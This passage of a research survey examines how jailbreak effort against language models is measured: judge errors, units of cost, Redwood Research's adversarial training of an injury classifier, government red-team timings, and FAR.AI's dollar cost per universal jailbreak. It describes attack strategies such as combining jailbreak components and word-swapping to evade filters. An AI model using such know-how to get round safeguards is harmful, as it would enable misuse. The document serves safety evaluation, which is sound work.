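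The mixture also explains why successes tend to come early. The easy requests break in the first few steps, which leaves mostly hard ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a tree-search attack on two recent Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with at most three steps per request. Just over half of the recorded first successes on each model came at the first step. Franco concludes that further iterations gain an attacker little. But the attack failed on more than 90% of requests, so the median effort is more than three steps, and a three-step test can't show how many more.

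### When the first success is false

When a trial stops at the first success, its result depends on the judge being right. If the judge wrongly calls a harmless answer harmful, the trial ends too soon and the model looks easier to break than it is. Stopping early also prevents the attack from finding a real success later.

Franco's results show how large this problem can be. In PAIR attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a panel of five judge models confirmed only 15.5% of the successes flagged during the attack, where confirmation required at least four judges to agree. That left 333 successes in 4,346 attempts, or 7.7%, which implies that the original scorer had flagged about half of all attempts. For the tree-search attack on Fable 5.1, the panel confirmed 93.8% of flagged successes. The error therefore varies too much between attacks for a single correction to work. The panel also saw only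 the flagged answers, so it could not find successes the scorer had missed.

Ehghaghi and colleagues relied on a single judge, and one of their examples of a successful PAIR attack looks like a false positive. The original request was about downloading pirated files without getting caught. By step 10, the attacking model had turned it into a question about sharing open-source software, and the target gave ordinary advice on that. The judge received the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so it could not detect that the attack had moved away from its goal.

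Effort figures are more credible when people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. Talokar and colleagues had people check 260 verdicts on whether the target had completed a stage of the attack. When the judge said it had, the people agreed 99% of the time.

### Choosing a unit

Each unit of effort leaves out something that an attacker may have to pay for:

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
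|---|---|---|
| Iterations | Rounds of an attack's search | How much work each round takes |
| Queries | Inputs sent to the target | Work on the attacker's own computers |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic done by the models | Human work, memory and waiting |
| Time | Hours until the first success | How many people or machines worked in parallel |
| Money | Everything the attacker pays for | Resources that cost the attacker nothing |

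Iterations are a poor unit for comparing attacks because an iteration of GCG takes far more work than an iteration of a template attack. Talokar and colleagues count attack plans, which also vary in size, from one to ten turns each.

The number of queries matters most when the target model runs on someone else's computers. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks on image classifiers may need more than 100,000 queries, which a company could easily notice. The number matters less to an attacker who has their own copy of an open model or uses a transfer attack.

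Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure attacks in FLOPs. They argue that multiplying FLOPs by a suitable factor gives energy, time or money, so a ranking by FLOPs holds for the other measures too. This is true only if the factor is the same for every attack compared. GCG can test its 128 candidates in parallel, but PAIR has to wait for each answer before it writes the next prompt, so PAIR may take longer per FLOP. An attacker using a commercial model also pays the seller's price per token, which may not be proportional to the compute used. Outsiders can't count FLOPs for a model whose size is secret.

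Time matters most when defenders can react. If a company finds and fixes weaknesses within a day, an attack that takes a week of uninterrupted access may never finish. Elapsed time can be misleading if the attacker rents more processors, so researchers also need to state how many machines or people worked on the attack.

Money is the unit that most closely matches the attacker's own decision, because the attacker can compare the amount spent with what a success is worth. It is also the least stable unit, because prices fall, some attackers use stolen accounts or free services, and volunteers may work for nothing. A later section covers how much people have spent on breaking frontier models.

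### Whether a costly attack counts as security

The models in Ehghaghi and colleagues' table took little effort to break, whichever unit is used to measure it. A GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. Templates and PAIR took no more than about 20 seconds. That would deter few attackers, but researchers disagree about whether a model that took much more effort to break would be secure.

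Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of the work factor from computer security, where engineers ask whether an attack is feasible for a realistic opponent and not just whether it is possible. An attacker who wants a profit will stop when the expected cost of a success exceeds its value. If each attempt costs $2 and one in 50 succeeds, a success costs $100 on average, and an attacker who expects to earn $60 from it has no reason to try. A defender could raise the expected cost of a success by making attempts more expensive or successes rarer.

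A company can also include the effort an attack takes in its estimate of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a simulation that does this. The user supplies the number of people who will attempt something harmful, how long they are likely to keep trying, their chance of success over time with and without the safeguards, and the expected damage from each success. Safeguards that only slow people down still reduce the estimated harm, because some people give up before they succeed.

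Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard. They accept that a defence may rely on attacks needing an impractical amount of computation, as cryptography does, but distinguish this from a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours. Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and hardly changes the owner's work. Adversarial training gives the defender no comparable advantage. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the compute needed for an attack grew more slowly than the compute used for training. Carlini and colleagues similarly want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as the best attack requires.

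Defenders of the work factor can reply that most attackers will put in only limited effort. If every harmful answer took a day of computing on a cluster, that would stop a great deal of casual misuse and petty fraud, even if it would not stop a government. Cryptography also relies on the amount of computation the best known attacks need, since nobody has proved that its main methods are unbreakable. The stricter standard treats every defence that can be broken as equally ineffective, but the effort needed to break each one matters to anyone deciding which of two models to release.

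The critics' best answer is that later attacks may take less effort than the measured ones. Cryptographers trust a method after many experts have spent years failing to break it, but the figures in Ehghaghi and colleagues' table come from three general attacks that nobody adapted to the models. The figures are upper limits, and a better attack could suddenly lower them. One attacker's work may also help all the others. The safety-case simulation includes a date on which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many harmful requests. After that date, everyone still trying progresses as fast as they would without safeguards. Someone who has taken 30 days to do what would have taken 3 without safeguards continues from day 3 at the faster pace.

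The effort needed for the first successful attack matters most for models whose weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw them or limit the number of attempts. On a hosted service, the company can block accounts and train against a published technique, so the effort needed can rise again after it falls. A claim about the work factor, meaning the effort needed to break the model, is therefore most credible when it gives the easiest known attack, the date of the test, and whether the attacker has to repeat the effort for each request. It should also count the work of inventing the attack.

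## An experiment that timed people attacking a trained classifier

FLOP counts leave out the attacker's own work. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the nonprofit AI-safety lab Redwood Research measured that work by paying people to attack a text classifier and timing them. Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time they needed for each successful attack, from 13 to 26 minutes with a purpose-built tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The researchers had hoped for a much larger increase.

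### A filter for injuries in stories

The system reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not describe an injury. A language model trained on fan fiction proposes a sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters estimates the probability that it describes an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system draws another sentence. Injuries stand in for catastrophes, meaning failures that a future AI system must never commit.

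The researchers chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training, but they still had to write a detailed definition. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death both counted. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected.

The classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. This threshold excluded more than half of the proposed sentences, including many harmless ones. It hardly affected the quality of the stories. Raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, and 50% would have meant no loss of quality. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so a strict filter would probably reduce quality more on a task with few good answers.

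### Three kinds of attack

The researchers trained a baseline classifier on ordinary story text, then collected attacks in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote texts by hand that described an injury but got a low score from the classifier. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased those texts. The researchers kept paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people check whether they still described an injury. This gave 12,514 examples, about a fifth of them injurious.
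3. Contractors rewrote existing injurious texts with the help of a tool, which gave 4,904 examples.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. GCG makes a similar shortlist from gradients, but here a person checked whether the text still described an injury. The researchers used people instead of an automated attack mainly because no program could make that check reliably.

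They then trained a new classifier after each round, adding that round's examples to the earlier ones. The researchers removed an ordinary text for every attack they added, so all four classifiers, including the baseline, were trained on 166,210 texts. Differences between the classifiers therefore come from the kind of training text, not the amount.

### How long the attacks took

For the main timed test, the researchers assigned each contractor a classifier at random each day, without saying which one it was. Other contractors then judged whether each submitted text really described an injury. The results for the baseline and the final classifier were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

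| Attackers | Baseline | After all three rounds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) | 2.0 times |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) | 2.2 times |

The test with the tool produced 1,584 texts against the four classifiers, and the judges found an injury in about 1,330 (84%) of them. The test without the tool was smaller, so its intervals are wider. The researchers calculated the intervals for the tool-assisted test by resampling individual attempts, but attempts by the same person tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

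Each time is the total time spent divided by the number of successes, so it includes the time contractors spent on texts they gave up on.

Doubling the average time makes little difference to an attacker who has an hour. If successes came at a steady rate, someone with the tool would have a 99% chance of at least one success within an hour against the baseline and a 90% chance against the final classifier. The average time would have to double six or seven more times to reach a 40-hour working week.

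The defender's work took much more time. While contractors were collecting training examples with the tool, each success took them 13 minutes at first and 22 after the researchers updated the classifier. About 3,000 of the resulting examples described an injury, so they must have taken at least 650 hours to write. The defender does that work only once, while every later success takes an attacker an extra 13 minutes. Redwood Research estimated that a 13-minute success cost about $8, so at the same rate a 26-minute one costs about $16.

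### Failures on ordinary text

On ordinary story text, the improvement looks far larger. About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences described a new injury, compared with about 0.002% of those that passed the final classifier, a fall of roughly a thousandfold. Almost all of it came from filtering with a strict threshold, which the baseline classifier did nearly as well:

| System | Injurious sentences per 100,000 |
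|---|---|
| No filter | About 2,400 |
| Baseline classifier | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| After handwritten attacks | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| After paraphrases | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| After tool-assisted attacks | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

Filtering with the baseline cut the rate about 800-fold. Adversarial training apparently cut it by a further factor of 1.4, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance.

These estimates come from 100,033 test texts, of which 2,447 described an injury. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two of those 2,447. Their estimated rates differ because the researchers gave more weight to prompts for which a classifier rejects most sentences. The system has to draw more sentences for such a prompt, which gives the classifier more chances to miss an injury. A prompt for which the classifier accepts one sentence in ten counts ten times as much as one for which it accepts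 them all.

The test could hardly have detected an improvement, because even a fall from two misses to zero could easily have been chance. The test text was also narrow. Ziegler explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that a sorting mistake had left the story generator trained mostly on fan fiction about one teenage spy.

Someone sampling ordinary text would have to check about 30,000 sentences to find one that got past the baseline classifier, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. An average failure rate weights each input by how often it occurs, but an attacker can search directly for rare failures. Adversarial training slowed that search without measurably changing the average rate, which is roughly what one would expect, since the attack texts looked quite unlike ordinary story text.

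### How the researchers revised their account

In its first post about the study, in May 2022, Redwood said that adversarial training had made the classifiers "significantly harder to break". A reader commented that the effort needed to attack them had only doubled, and that the first doubling was probably the easiest. Ziegler replied that the team had also hoped for more. He guessed that a person without the tool would still need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure.

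The figures for attacks without the tool came later and changed between versions of the paper. The abstract on the conference website says that adversarial training tripled the attack time without tools, but gives no times. In the published paper, Ziegler and colleagues say that the time doubled. They estimate that it increased by a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5, so a tripling is possible but not the best estimate.

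The estimate of how much the tool helped changed even more. In an early trial, one contractor succeeded every 20 minutes with the tool but only once in 3.5 hours without it, which suggested that the tool made attacks ten times as fast. In the later test with more people, it made them only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team called the tone of its first post "too positive" and said it regretted giving a misleading impression. It also reported that a researcher using the tool had needed only about 40 minutes to write a text in which a character unmistakably dies, and that the classifier gave the text a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The paper mentions a very similar text that took about an hour.

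The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted texts as harmless, although people had labelled most texts of this kind injurious. Adversarial training seems to have raised their scores just enough to cross a 0.2% threshold. The gain in attack time may therefore depend on such a strict threshold.

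### Why the gain was small

Redwood Research offers several explanations. The classifier was small and, by the team's count, learned from only about 6,000 adversarial examples. Most were borderline cases, because contractors had to lower the score as much as they could while keeping some injury in the text. Training on vague hints of injury may do little to prevent failures on explicit descriptions of it.

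The researchers also updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted attacks. Many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it, so much of the new data repeated the same weakness. Frequent updates would have forced them to find other tactics. This may be why Howe and colleagues' language models, which trained on fresh attacks in every round, gained much more robustness. That study's automated attacks and simpler tasks could also account for the difference.

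The team suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of its contractors' attacks. If so, 26 minutes is the time needed by attackers who write like those contractors, and someone with a different style might need less. The final classifier caught most texts written against the earlier ones, but those texts came from the same kind of attack, so they don't show how well it would handle other styles.

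Redwood concludes from the study that robustness is unlikely to be easy to achieve on hard tasks. It does not take the study as evidence that adversarial training can't work, because better training choices might have produced a larger gain.

### What else affects the time

The times depend on who the attackers are. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied contractors for the project, found that the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning, and patience. Researchers on Ziegler's team found more explicit failures than the contractors did, partly because they used different tactics. The contractors' average time can therefore overstate the effort an expert needs.

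Attackers get faster with practice and can slow down when tired. If the contractors had attacked the baseline in the first week and the final classifier in the last, either effect could have been mistaken for a difference between the classifiers. The random daily assignments largely prevent this. Contractors could still learn tricks for one classifier during a day's work, even without knowing which it was. They also found the task much more frustrating without the tool, and that frustration may have slowed them independently of the classifier.

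The study measured the average time between successes for people who already knew the task, so it doesn't include the time a newcomer would need to learn the tool and find a tactic that works. Surge AI's workers reported that all their initial tricks failed, but that once they found an approach that worked, they could use variations of it. The time to a first success could therefore be much longer than 26 minutes for a beginner, or shorter for someone copying a known tactic.

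A better tool would shorten the times without any change to the classifier. This one already gave attackers a lot of help, including a live score and information from the classifier's gradients. An outsider who could see only whether the filter accepted a sentence would probably take longer. But Redwood listed obvious improvements it had not built, such as suggesting whole phrases instead of single words.

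The definition of a failure may matter most. People labelling the training data could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", but "Unsure" was missing from the test because of a misunderstanding with the supplier. Many borderline texts therefore counted as successful attacks. If these made up 10% of the successes against the baseline and 40% against the final classifier, leaving them out would raise the time per success from 13 to about 14 minutes for the baseline and from 26 to about 43 minutes for the final classifier. Adversarial training would then have tripled the time instead of doubling it.

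Those percentages are invented, but the bias probably runs in that direction. A researcher rated the severity of the injuries in ten texts per classifier, without knowing which classifier each text had fooled. The injuries tended to be milder after more adversarial training. The doubling may therefore understate how much harder it became for contractors to write a text with an explicit injury. In the interview, Ziegler said the team should have tested the classifier on a narrow definition of injury and trained it on a wider one, to leave a margin of safety.

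Most of these problems are not unique to this study, and other ways of measuring human effort have their own problems. Nasr and colleagues' contest counted submissions instead of hours, and government testers have timed jailbreaks of deployed systems, as the next section describes. Successive versions of a deployed system usually differ in more than their adversarial training, as OpenAI's GPT models did. Ziegler and colleagues could attribute the extra minutes to adversarial training because their classifiers had the same design and the same amount of training data, and contractors attacked them in random order.

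## Time and money spent to break deployed AI systems

Testers have also timed attacks on publicly available AI systems and estimated what the attacks cost. But a deployed system usually combines a trained model with filters and monitoring, so a slow or expensive attack doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Experts at the institute, a government body, pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find one for requests about biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the later one. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests respectively.

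The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The testers expect a novice would take far longer than their experts did.

The time also varied with the type of request, the company and the attacker's access:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
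| Company, both for biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes (public weights) | 5 hours (well-defended hosted model) |

Companies can add monitors that check only for biological misuse, which leaves other requests less protected. The UK AI Security Institute says a category of requests with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend, because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate questions. When a model's weights are public, attackers can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitors.

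In a public contest, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and differences in general ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) attributes the large improvements to companies' investment in defences instead.

### What two timings can support

The 40-fold increase is partly due to a difference in the work being timed. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so the figure leaves out the time someone else spent discovering it. The seven-hour figure includes the time spent inventing a new attack, which later attackers could reuse in minutes until the company blocked it.

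Chance could also account for much of the difference. If an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of work, the time to a first success varies so widely that a single time for each system is weak evidence of the averages. Under that assumption, an observed ratio of 42 gives a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of 1.1 to about 1,600.

The institute doesn't name the systems, so readers can't tell whether the same company made both. Two recent models from different companies differed about tenfold, so a change of company could explain part of the increase. But the testers had six more months to improve their methods before the second test, which would make the increase look smaller than it was. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

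The tested versions may also differ from the public ones. The institute sometimes tests systems before release or with different safeguards, and it reports the attacks it finds so that companies can fix them. A released system may therefore take longer to break than the tested one did.

The comparison shows that an expert could need most of a working day to break at least one system from 2024 or 2025. Two systems are too few to show how fast safeguards are improving across the industry.

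### A price for each jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measured the effort needed to break AI systems in money instead of time. Their *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

They built jailbreaks by combining 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. More than 100 million combinations were possible. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced attacker put together another 500. Each combination went through up to three rounds of testing:

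1. The researchers tried it on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.
2. If it succeeded on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new requests in that area.
3. If it again succeeded on at least half, they ran it on all 72 requests in the area. They called it universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

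The number of combinations that proved universal in at least one area was as follows:

| Model | Out of 1,000 random | Out of 500 expert-guided | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The searches therefore cost roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

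A newer model was not always harder to break. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### How the cost formula works

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak can stop at the first. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected cost of a first success in each area. In simplified notation, their formula is

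cost = c · [K₁ + s · (K₂ − K₁)] · (V / W) · D

The formula assumes an attacker who tests combinations in random order, with a quick check before a longer one:

- c is the average price of one query.
- K₁ is the number of queries in the quick check, which is 8.
- s is the share of combinations that pass the quick check.
- K₂ is the number of queries needed to confirm that a jailbreak is universal, which is 103. A much smaller test could not reliably distinguish a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%.
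- V is the number of combinations, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both checks. V / W is therefore the expected number of combinations tried before one succeeds.
- D is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose a query costs $0.02, 10% of 1,000 combinations pass the quick check, and ten of the combinations are universal jailbreaks that always pass both checks. Each combination takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries on average. The attacker tries about 100 combinations, which takes 1,750 queries and costs $35 before the correction.

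The correction measures how similar the successful jailbreaks are. The similarity of two jailbreaks is the number of components they share divided by the number of different components in the pair, leaving out any component that every combination contains. If n jailbreaks are equally successful and every pair has similarity r, the correction becomes

D = 1 + (n − 1) · r

If ten jailbreaks have nothing in common, D is 1 and the cost stays at $35. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, D is 5.5 and the cost rises to about $193. If all ten are identical, D is 10 and the cost is $350, as if only one had worked. Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed than a model with one weakness that appears in ten versions.

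That is sensible as a measure of exposure, but it doesn't follow from their description of the attacker. Someone who tries combinations from this set in random order needs, on average, the same number of tries whether or not the ten successful ones are alike. The correction makes more sense for attackers whose own combinations may lack the shared component, or for a company that could block all ten with one fix.

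With the correction, the estimated costs for the two weaker models were:

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

As in the UK tests, biological requests were the best defended. If the attacker skipped the quick check, the costs would rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

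The choice of formula can change which area looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 and calls cyber the model's weakest area. By the formula above, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which random search succeeded. The $24 appears to be a simple average, like the $58 the announcement gives for an attack that it says worked in every area tested. However, the tests found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on Grok 4.5.

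All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The formula includes only the price of queries, not the work of building the tools or replacing accounts that the company blocks. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare models, not to estimate what an outsider would pay.

### When no attack succeeds

If each of 1,000 random tries has an independent chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%:

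(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Finding no jailbreak in 1,000 tries rules out success rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The limit after n failures is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average, and 300,000 of 100 million possible combinations would work.

The limit is higher if the tries are not independent. FAR.AI's combinations share components, so when one fails, similar ones are more likely to fail. If the 1,000 tries gave only as much information as 200 independent ones, the limit would be 1.5%. The expert's 500 failures are further evidence of robustness, but the rule does not cover them because the expert did not choose the combinations at random.

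Timm and colleagues used the rule to estimate, with 95% confidence, that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. They give the same figure for biological requests on the other two models, and for attackers who skip the quick check. Their other estimates vary several-fold with the model and the procedure, so the $14,200 is probably only a rough minimum.

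Errors in judging the answers may also have left some effective jailbreaks out of the counts. The automated judges missed 24% of the answers that people counted as successful attacks, and 33% of those about biology. If misses were equally likely for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. Misses must have been more likely for some jailbreaks than for others, because ten passed the test for biological requests on Grok 4.3.

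This is less likely to explain the zeros for the two strongest models. When people checked 200 answers from slightly older Anthropic and OpenAI models, they found no successful attacks that the judges had missed.

More importantly, the tests excluded attacks that revise their text in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left these out because they would have taken too many queries across so many combinations and requests. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, and Nasr and colleagues' searches broke several defences that had withstood fixed attacks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The $14,200 is therefore a minimum only for random search with these components, and another method might cost less.

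The same reasoning applies to the testing hours that developers report. Anthropic, for example, has described "thousands of hours of red teaming" of its filters, meaning attacks intended to find their weaknesses. If testers worked for 3,000 hours without a success, the average time to a success could still be as short as 1,000 hours, or shorter if future attackers are better than the testers. A total also combines hours from people with very different skills, so it can't be compared directly with one expert's seven hours.

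### How much depends on the searcher

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. An attacker who tries combinations one at a time would need about 16 tries on average with random search and 1.3 with the expert's choices. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's choices raised the rate from 1.8% to 46%, which lowers the average from about 56 tries to about two.

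The search method made a larger difference than which of the two models was attacked. Expert guidance reduced the number of tries by a factor of 12 on Grok 4.5 and 26 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro took 3.5 times as many random tries as breaking Grok 4.5, and 1.7 times as many expert-guided tries.

If an expert-guided try cost as much as a random one, the average cost for Grok 4.5 would fall from $58 to less than $5. The actual cost would be higher, because successful combinations go through all three rounds of testing and the expert's time costs money. Even so, a skilled attacker's queries would clearly cost less than $58 on average.

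The ranking of weak points was more stable than the prices. Random search and the expert tended to succeed most in the same areas on the same models (correlation 0.93). But both worked from the same components, so an attacker with different methods might find other weaknesses.

An attacker may not need much skill if someone else has already written a jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

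A model can also refuse almost every direct harmful request and still be easy to break. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers used one short, reusable attack.

### Newer leaderboards

More recent tests mostly report success rates instead of hours or dollars. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that runs public attack contests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In early December 2026, its figures for three models released in November were:

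| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, the first success on a biological request would take about 34 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 16 on Gemini 4 Neon. These numbers are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because succeeding once is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests. Biological requests were also slightly easier to jailbreak than chemical ones on all three models, whereas FAR.AI found the opposite for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two organisations used different requests and attacks, so the difference doesn't show that biological safeguards have weakened.

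In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke any model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the messages were spread evenly, each model received about 219,000, and even a 0.3% success rate would mean more than 650 successes.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes another new leaderboard, which combines a test of refusals under common attacks with tests of whether models still answer harmless questions. The combined score helps buyers choose a model, but it doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes.

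### Which defence deserves the credit

Suppose 10% of attempts get past a model's trained refusals, and a separate filter lets through 5% of those. If the two are independent, one attempt in 200 succeeds. Adversarial training that cuts the first rate to 5% would raise the average number of attempts needed for a success to 400, and so would a better filter that cuts the second rate to 2.5%. Someone who sees only the complete system's answers can't tell which change the company made.

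The testers credit a combination of defences. The UK AI Security Institute lists safety training, real-time monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the Anthropic and OpenAI systems to more than a year of work on layered defences. Neither group measured how much each defence contributed.

The UK timings are only weak evidence of why some attacks took longer than others. The same model took 10 minutes to break for one type of request and five hours for another, which could be due to a monitor for biological misuse or to extra training on biological requests. Models with public weights may be easier to break because attackers can switch off the monitors or because they can remove the trained refusals. This comparison also involves different models.

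Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more before answering, partly because they have more opportunity to detect an attack. A company may therefore be able to make its system more robust by changing a setting, without new training or a new filter.

Training and filtering overlap, because many filters are trained classifiers, and a company can train them on attacks just as it trains the main model. Adversarial training of the filter could therefore have made a system harder to break even if the main model's resistance had not changed.

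To measure how much adversarial training contributes, testers would need the same model trained with and without it, and each version with the filters on and off. They could then randomly assign attackers to the four systems, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their classifiers. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a hosted system unless its developer gives them access to all four.
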